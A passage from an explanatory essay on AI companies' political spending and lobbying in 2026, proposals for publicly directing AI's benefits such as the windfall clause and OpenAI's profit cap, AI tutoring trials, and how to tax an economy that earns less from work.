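The study can't establish cause the way a randomized trial could. Democratic erosion is rare, so the result rests on a modest number of cases, and unequal countries may share other weaknesses that the models miss. Hungary and Poland, two of the most discussed cases, had fairly low income inequality by world standards. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss, and it offers a political reason for redistribution in addition to relieving poverty.

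### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's companies and investors put large sums into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit if they don't coordinate with a candidate. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (Many campaigns also paid for advertisements made with AI. That is a separate kind of spending, and the $79 million does not measure it.)

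The money came from two opposed networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. It told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported the company's donation in February. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, since a gift that pays for other advocacy can free other donors' money for campaigns.

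The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, 42% of it for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) was right to warn against reading the result as a simple victory for industry money, because the better-funded side lost and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

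After that, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the AI money spent in contested races supported candidates who lost.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
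| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, depending on the count | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

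Most of these figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Her entries for the competitive races called by the day after the election add up to roughly $7.1 million of AI money backing losers in six races and $1.8 million backing winners in two. Both sums exclude North Carolina's 1st District because AI groups backed opposite sides there. Her headline total of $250 million includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much as AI.

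Industry groups can still advertise high win rates by backing candidates who are already likely to win. The crypto network Fairshake announced that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Money given to a candidate who was sure to win can't have caused the victory, but it may buy goodwill, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that it buys meetings.

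Large donors generally had a bad year. In *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"*, Gioino (2026) reports that Elon Musk spent more than $200 million on the Texas Senate race and his side lost. A forecaster told her that outside spending predicts results poorly and that small donors' contributions predict them well, although small donations may only predict results because popular candidates attract them.

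Election results can't measure deterrence, such as a legislator dropping a bill because he has seen what happened to Bores. The advertisements also didn't always tell voters what was at stake. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined over 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates, and found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The industry would have less reason to campaign on other issues if it expected its own cause to be popular.

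### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies spent little on registered lobbying until recently. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, by comparison, reported about $24 million in 2024. These totals predate the 2026 fights over federal law and leave out much of what makes a company influential.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and result from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model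 escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the department, and the companies they checked could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Anthropic's draft bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace. He compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress that would override much the same laws. Anthropic's bill would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. It would also let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security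 and automated AI research, but thinks the company's business interests prevailed.

In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft bill translated the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", that the harm thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He called the override wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz's main objection is that a government facing an irreversible danger must be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

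凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports the account Amodei gave in December. He accepted responsibility for an override that was too broad, and said he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. He also said that in 2024 he personally wrote alternative structures for a California safety bill, SB 1047, drafted most of his company's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. His critics asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing the law that governs it.

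That question applies even if his proposals are good. Amodei was arguing for more regulation than most of his competitors wanted, so this wasn't simply a case of industry buying its way out of regulation. But few citizens could get their own draft to congressional staff or reach a governor by phone. Publication did work as a check, since the company promised changes within days, but the text became public only because someone leaked it.

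### Laws the industry did not stop

State legislatures have passed AI safety laws over the objections of much of the industry. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after intense lobbying, then signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Stan reports that voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

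Lobbying weakened these laws. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, which is much milder than the liability and shutdown duties in SB 1047. New York's governor narrowed the RAISE Act before signing it. Counting the laws that passed would therefore overstate how often the industry lost.

The companies were also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing in part that it would hold all large developers to standards Anthropic already followed. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a safety bill while OpenAI objected to the AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Legislatures can pass rules more easily when a major company disagrees with the others, but they can't count on such a split over taxes or ownership, where the companies' interests are more alike. Even when state laws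 pass, a single federal statute could override them all.

### What campaign-finance rules can change

Contribution limits restrict how much one donor may give a candidate. In the 2026 cycle, an American could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election. The limits make candidates less dependent on any one backer, but they don't apply to donations to super PACs, because the Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech. Andreessen could therefore give Leading the Future over 7,000 times as much as he could give a candidate.

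Countries without that constraint can cap campaign spending itself. Brazil did so for mayoral elections in 2016, using a formula that gave otherwise similar towns different limits. *Money and Politics* (2022), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão, uses those differences as a natural experiment. Tighter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to win re-election. This is good evidence that caps increase competition for office. It is less clear whether they make policy more equal.

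Disclosure lets voters discount a message because of who funded it. In experiments for *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack advertisement did its target less damage when viewers learned who had funded it. But disclosure rules have to reveal the real funder. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules. Disclosure also helps only if journalists or opponents tell voters who paid, as they did in the Texas Senate race, where the Democrat made Musk's spending a campaign theme.

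Public funding gives candidates another source of money. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office who accept spending limits. In *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (2022), Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities before and after the change and estimated that the vouchers raised the number of donors by about 350% and the number of candidates by 86%. But Mitchell Kilborn and Arjun Vishwanath found in *Public Money Talks Too* (2022) that publicly funded state legislators represented their districts' views less well than privately funded ones.

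Vouchers also leave outside groups free to spend. Amazon put about $1.5 million into a business committee for Seattle's 2019 council elections, and most of the candidates it backed lost. This is only one election in one city, but it suggests that where courts forbid spending caps, a realistic aim for public funding is to ensure that candidates opposed by a rich industry can still afford to reach voters.

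## The case for using government to direct the benefits of AI

Limits on an industry's political influence matter mainly because of what elected governments could do with the freedom they gain. One possibility is to steer AI towards uses that help most people and make sure those people receive the benefits. The argument for giving governments this job has four premises:

1. The people who develop a technology choose its direction, including whether it replaces workers or helps them.
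2. Some of AI's benefits are public goods, which markets undersupply.
3. Companies can withdraw voluntary promises to share what they earn.
4. Only governments can tax, compel and guarantee access.

Some AI developers agree with much of this. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects the hard part of an AI boom to be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", and he wants governments to help. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invited policy ideas from the public, offered research grants of up to $100,000 and drew over 400 responses. Such policies could cost Anthropic and OpenAI money, so their agreement carries some weight, though they also gain by joining the debate early enough to shape it.

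### Direction and countervailing power

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the people who control a technology usually develop it to suit their own interests and ideas. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney invented in 1793, removed seeds from cotton so cheaply that plantations spread across the American South. Planters and textile firms grew rich, and slavery expanded with the crop.

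They argue that workers gain from a new machine if it makes additional workers more valuable to the firm and workers can claim part of the gain. Suppose ten people make 100 chairs a day, and a machine then lets five people make 120. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 24, but if a sixth worker would add only one more chair, the owner has little reason to hire anyone or raise pay.

Workers claim their share of the gains through countervailing power, John Kenneth Galbraith's term for the ability of organised groups, such as unions, to bargain with large firms. Acemoglu and Johnson also apply the idea to voters and political movements. Britain is one of their main cases. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and wages rose 123%. Acemoglu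 and Johnson credit the change partly to new industries that needed more workers, such as railways, and partly to unions, factory laws and the campaign for the vote.

Allen instead thinks wages lagged because early industry was short of capital, and caught up once profits had paid for enough investment. The dates also fit poorly with the idea that votes raised wages. Wages began to catch up in the 1840s, but most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Britain is good evidence that the gains from technology can largely bypass workers for two generations, but weaker evidence that political power then raised their wages. It may also be a poor guide to an AI economy, in which strikes could do less to back up votes.

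### Benefits that markets undersupply

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that a seller can't easily keep from people who don't pay. Early warnings of epidemics are an example. A company that used AI to provide these warnings would struggle to charge most of the people they protected, so it would invest less than the warnings are worth to society. Much AI safety research has the same problem, since rivals can copy the results.

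Markets also neglect people who are too poor to pay, even for mostly private goods such as vaccines. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of these vaccines were already far along by 2009, so the money probably did more to expand supply than to redirect research. The commitment is still a useful model for AI, because a government can promise to pay for a result without deciding how to achieve it. The Gates Foundation's role also shows that governments aren't the only possible funders.

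### The windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Private promises could spread some of AI's benefits if companies kept them. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause defines such profits as a share of world output, which is now $123.6 trillion a year, so a 1% threshold would be about $1.24 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion in annual profit and owed 20% of the amount above that threshold would give away about $153 billion.

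Signing costs a company little now because such profits are so unlikely, and it may win the company some goodwill. But by the time the company owed anything under the clause, it would be rich enough to fight the clause in court or move its profits into a firm that had never signed.

OpenAI's profit cap came closest to putting the idea into practice. When OpenAI (2019) set up a for-profit arm, it limited what investors and employees could earn and promised everything above the limit to the nonprofit that controlled it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, or at most $1 billion on $10 million. The company expected to set lower limits for later investors, but warned that it might change the structure as the world changed.

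OpenAI's profit cap may have loosened before it was removed. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply it sixfold in ten years. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares that October. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant giving it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

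Whether the public lost by this depends on how well OpenAI does. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received any value above the maximum that investors and employees could receive. It now has 26% of the company plus the warrant. Ignoring the warrant, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit as long as the company is worth less than about 1.35 times that maximum. If the maximum were $1 trillion and the company were worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit's share would be $312 billion instead of $200 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, its share would be $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The real figures are unknown because OpenAI has not published the final caps or the full terms of the warrant. But the public gave up the most in the situation the cap was meant for, where one AI company captures an enormous part of the world's wealth.

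State officials preserved part of the original promise. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had legal power over its restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Delaware's review took over a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, counts 20 concessions. Directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions, and a Foundation committee can stop the release of a model. Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) reports that the Foundation would keep control of the company's board even if it sold its whole stake. The critics' main worry is that nearly the same people sit on the Foundation's board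 and the company's.

A foundation can also own wealth without distributing much of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.02% of its holdings, though it had held those shares for only two months. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but when the critics wrote in November 2025, it had not said when it would spend the money.

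One broken promise isn't enough to estimate how often companies will break others. OpenAI's profit cap was also easier to drop than a well-drafted windfall clause would be, because the company had openly kept the right to change it. Legislatures can repeal laws too, but they must do it in public, and voters can punish them for it.

### Electricity for American farms

In the early 1930s about 90% of homes in American towns and cities had electricity, but only about 10% of farms did. Power companies doubted they would recover the cost of running lines to scattered farms. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, nearly four-fifths by 1950 and over 90% by the mid-1950s.

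Economic recovery and wartime farm incomes would have brought electricity to some of these farms anyway. To isolate the loans' effect, *Flip the Switch* (2015), by Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, compares changes within counties during the 1930s. It finds that the loans raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent falls in land values, but did much less for the rest of the local economy. The programme also put pressure on private companies, some of which extended lines to the most profitable farms before a cooperative could reach them.

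Rural electrification is strong evidence that public money can extend a service to people the market has left without it for decades. But the US government mainly supplied cheap credit and technical help. Farmers built and ran the networks, and the programme did not force power companies to connect anyone, so it is poor evidence that only a government can guarantee access.

A grid connection may also change little by itself. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram randomly offered subsidised connections to rural households in Kenya. They found no meaningful effects on income, health or education in the medium run. One likely reason is that families who could barely afford a connection could afford few appliances.

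### Access to AI tutors

AI tutoring is an obvious candidate for a public guarantee of access, because good human tutors help children a great deal but cost thousands of dollars per child each year. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pools 14 experiments on AI and learning and finds an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). For scale, a gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

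Three randomized trials reported in 2026 had very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google ran with Fab AI in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy website, in remedial maths sessions in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied an assistant that the University of Maryland built for its own courses.

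| Trial | Design | Use of the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 maths classes, eight weeks of lessons, randomized by class | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | 18 middle schools, two school years, randomized by grade within each school | The median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test |
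| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, one semester, randomized by instructor | About 15% used it at least once | −0.37 on final grades between sections of the same course, −0.29 across all courses |

Results were better where institutions did more with the tool. Teachers in Sierra Leone set the goal of each lesson, put students in pairs to work with the AI, and then led a discussion. In Tennessee, the tutor was one click away during a compulsory session, but students consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Their gains were about what Khan Academy produces without AI. In Maryland, the assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term.

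The trials can't establish that institutions decide the result, because they differ in country, student age, subject, length, AI model and how teachers used the tool. Two measured learning with standard tests and the third with course grades. The comparison classes in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons, while 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools gave comparison students other maths software at least some of the time. Google was also testing its own product, although it hired an outside firm to write and run the exams.

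The Maryland result may not be about AI. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, finds such a large loss implausible when so few students opened the tool. If the whole effect came from the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to drop by nearly two standard deviations (0.29/0.15). Instructors may have taught differently once the assistant was available. With only 30 instructors, the result could also be due to chance, and the estimate across all courses was not significant at the 5% level.

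A better test gives every school the same software and varies only the support. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, did this in 83 government schools in India that all had Khan Academy, and found large gains from helping schools use it. This is the best evidence here that institutions matter, though it concerns practice software rather than an AI tutor.

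Equal access may also widen gaps. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at maths gained more, and in Maryland the estimated losses were over twice as large among students whose parents had not been to college. A public body that offers everyone a tool therefore needs to find out who benefits. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost did this by asking for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

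### The case against public direction

Perhaps governments don't need to direct the benefits, because competition already spreads them. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value that technological advances created in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers received most of the rest. He inferred this from how far productivity gains led to higher profits instead of lower prices.

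This seriously challenges the assumption that AI companies will keep most of the value AI creates. But Nordhaus measured an economy that already had antitrust law, progressive taxes and, for much of the period, strong unions, so his figure does not describe markets left alone. It also leaves out inventions that nobody made because they would not have been profitable. Even a small share of AI's value could be a huge sum. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year and its developers kept 2.2%, they would have $220 billion, over 1,700 times what Leading the Future and its affiliates raised in the second half of 2025.

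Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) raises a different problem, which is that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, and no central office could keep up with it. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less, even if they never learn why. A ministry that decided which AI applications the country needed would have to guess at much of this knowledge. Amodei similarly argues that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs.

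The largest of the 2026 education trials fits Hayek's argument well. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, which had 7,200 students in total. One instructor might build a simulated negotiation and another a coach that answered questions with questions. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The researchers plausibly credit the instructors' knowledge of their students, but no group in the trial used a centrally designed tool for comparison. The instructors also relied on central technical support.

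Hayek's objection is strong against officials who pick applications but much weaker against officials who pay for access. A school that receives money for AI tutoring can use its teachers' knowledge to decide how to spend it, and a citizen who receives cash can use their own. The objection also applies to a large AI company that designs one product for every classroom in the world.

Governments can fail even when they have the knowledge they need. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries often obtain regulation designed for their own benefit, because each firm has a lot at stake and each voter very little. Agencies also tend to outlive their purpose. The successor to the Rural Electrification Administration was still making electricity loans decades after almost every farm had power. *Making AI Work for the Public* (Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia, 2025) found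 that American states and cities mostly used AI to speed up existing work, such as drafting memos and translating documents. Public bodies that have found only modest uses for AI in their own offices may not be good at choosing uses for everyone else. Officials may also abuse any new powers they receive.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that states can control AI at all. He argues that law works by judging the conduct of legal persons and punishing them, but autonomous software is not a legal person and punishment does not deter it. Governments that build such software into their own work lose still more control. This is a good reason to worry about AI agents that no identifiable person runs, but it is a weaker argument against taxes and access rules, which apply to the owners of AI companies and data centres. For example, OpenAI's owners had to negotiate with two state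 attorneys general for about a year.

The last objection, which might be called the democracy fallacy, holds that voters can't be expected to redirect AI's wealth because the founders of many democracies designed them to protect property from voters. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic would make it harder for a majority to abolish debts or divide property equally. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and supporters needed 18 years to overturn the decision by constitutional amendment. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo argue in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that many democracies inherited constitutions from outgoing dictatorships, and that these democracies redistribute less than others.

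Voting does make a difference, though critics are right that it doesn't guarantee redistribution. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), Acemoglu and three colleagues found that countries which became democratic went on to collect substantially more tax as a share of their economies, but they found no reliable fall in inequality. The income tax did arrive after 18 years, but a delay that long would do serious harm if AI changed the economy within five.

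### The premises that survive

Voluntary promises are the weakest basis for sharing AI's wealth. OpenAI dropped the cap legally, and the remaining protections exist largely because public officials had the power to demand them. The public-goods premise also holds up, but it justifies paying for neglected uses of AI, not managing every use. Developers do strongly influence a technology's direction, though they share that influence with customers and with governments that fund research.

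Governments can pay for access to AI on a scale few others can match, but the results depend on the schools, cooperatives and firms that use the money. This is more accurate than the claim that only governments can tax, compel and guarantee access, which needs the most revision. Private groups can't lawfully tax people, but cooperatives and foundations can extend access, and access is of little use to people without the means or support to use it. Governments will also have to raise this money while revenue from taxes on work may be shrinking.

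## Taxing an economy that earns less from work

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, mainly income tax on wages and payroll taxes, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, governments will need to raise more from other taxes. The taxes they choose will affect how concentrated ownership becomes, as well as how much revenue they raise.

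### Why the tax base shrinks

Tax revenue from labour and capital is

R = Y(t_L·s_L + t_K·s_K)

where R is revenue and Y is national income. The labour share s_L and the capital share s_K add up to 1, and t_L and t_K are the average tax rates on the two kinds of income.

Suppose national income is 100, with a 30% tax on wages and a 15% tax on capital income. When workers receive 60% of income, the wage tax raises 18 and the capital tax raises 6, for a total of 24. If workers' share falls to 20%, the wage tax raises 6 and the capital tax raises 12, so revenue drops to 18. To get back to 24, the government could raise the capital tax to 22.5% or double the wage tax to 60%. It could also wait for the economy to grow by a third, which takes about ten years at 3% a year.

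Revenue need not fall in absolute terms. Suppose wages stay at 60 while capital income grows from 40 to 240. The labour share is again 20%, but Y is now 300 and revenue is 54. The government collects a smaller share of the economy but far more money than before. The danger for public budgets is that AI replaces workers without adding much to output.

The actual gap between the two rates may be wider than in this example. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the US taxed labour at effective rates of 25.5% to 33.5%, and new equipment and software at about 5%. If all capital income in the example were taxed at 5%, the same fall in the labour share would cut revenue from 20 to 10.

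Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Five of the companies that supply or distribute AI, including Microsoft and Alphabet, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of that tax is only postponed, because a company that deducts the cost of a data centre immediately has less to deduct later, but a company that invests more every year can keep postponing it.

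Above a certain rate, raising wage taxes no longer increases revenue. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) uses a standard model to show that wage taxes can raise at most s_L/(1 + ε·s_L) of output, where s_L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε = 0.5, that maximum drops from 46% of output to 18% as the labour share falls from 60% to 20%. American governments now collect more than that 18%, about 25% of GDP, in taxes of all kinds.

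### Six taxes compared

| Tax | Who pays it | What it discourages | How easily people avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate profit | Profitable companies, and so mainly their shareholders | Investment, unless firms can deduct its full cost | Multinationals can book profits in low-tax countries |
| Capital gains | Investors who sell assets for more than they paid | Selling | Owners can delay selling, and American heirs escape tax on gains made before a death |
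| Wealth | Rich owners, every year | Saving, and staying in the country | Owners can move or undervalue private companies |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends | Paid work, since wages buy less | Hard for everyday purchases, easier for spending abroad |
| Automated labour | Firms that replace people with machines | Automation, including the useful kind | Easy if the law defines "robot" loosely |
| AI use | AI sellers, who pass part of the cost to customers | Using AI | Sellers can change how they charge, and users can run open-weight models themselves |

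Korinek and Lockwood judge such taxes by whether they fall on normal returns or on rents. A normal return is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, and a rent is anything above that. If investors would have built a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 20%, a government could in principle take the other 12 points without losing the data centre. But it is hard to tell luck from rent. An investor who backs ten AI companies, nine of which fail, needs a huge profit on the tenth to break even. If a windfall tax took most of that profit, the investor might not back any of them.

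They prefer a consumption tax for raising revenue from an economy with little human work. A constant 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, because $125 then buys $100 of goods. It doesn't penalise saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. They estimate that an American consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace every other tax. Many countries could start by raising the rate of their existing value-added tax, a consumption tax collected at each stage of production.

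Taxes on automated labour are harder to define. A factory robot is easy to count, but accounting software also does work that clerks used to do, and a new firm pays no tax for clerks it never hired. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics find robot taxes hard to define, administer and justify. But in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles conclude that a government should tax robots temporarily, while workers who can no longer retrain are still in the labour force.

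A tax on AI use usually means a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only to final consumers, because taxing a firm's tools makes production less efficient. Supporters of token taxes often want to tax business use too, to offset the tax advantage a firm gains when it replaces an employee with AI. Korinek and Lockwood set aside the use of taxes to steer technology, so they haven't refuted this argument. If the tax code already favours machines, a modest tax on business use could correct that distortion.

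### The argument for taxing capital itself

A consumption tax does little to limit the power that comes with wealth. The owner of a trillion-dollar AI company who spends $100 million a year on himself would pay tax on a ten-thousandth of his fortune, and he could use the rest to buy newspapers or fund candidates.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue for a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one. They revise Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit. They think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers to use them. As the rich accumulated machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, extra machines stay useful without extra workers, and almost all income goes to owners.

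Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, the United States is estimated at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The rich also save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If one fortune grows by 10% a year and another of the same size grows by 8%, the first will be two and a half times as large as the second after 50 years.

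Trammell and Patel acknowledge that their tax would reduce saving, which would permanently slow growth in an economy that grows by accumulating machines. They favor it anyway because they think redistributing capital is the only way to keep "real power" widely held. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. Roughly half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned, so taxing it should discourage saving less than taxing the living does.

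In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes the normal return on capital can switch to a consumption tax and leave everyone better off. Trammell and Patel concede the point about efficiency in a note added in January 2026, but reply that a flat consumption tax would still let ownership concentrate completely. Korinek and Lockwood have the better argument for someone who cares only about what people can afford to buy, but their argument is much weaker for someone who also cares about who controls the machines.

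Other respondents question the scenario. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, singles out the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is then essentially the only remedy. He found it hard to keep track of several separate issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast machines wear out and who really pays a tax. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated or false assumptions.

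While people still work with machines, a capital tax that reduces investment also lowers wages, so workers bear part of the tax. Under full automation, they would have few wages to lose. Trammell and Patel's argument therefore supports building the means to value and tax large fortunes now, but it gives little support for imposing very high rates before machines can do most work.

Korinek and Lockwood themselves turn to capital taxes in a more extreme scenario, where AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest almost everything. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. They compare the government's problem to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best annual tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With other standard assumptions and 20% growth before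 tax, it is about 11%. If a capital stock of 100 grows at that 20% rate, the 11% tax collects 13.2 in the first year and the 4% tax collects 4.8, but the 4% tax collects more each year from the fifteenth year on.

### Capital that can leave

Owners of capital can respond to a tax by investing elsewhere. Existing factories stay where they are, but as equipment wears out, owners can replace it abroad. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5% a year and investors send all new investment to a lower-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as the higher-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes one year. Automation would also remove a major reason to stay, the need for skilled workers.

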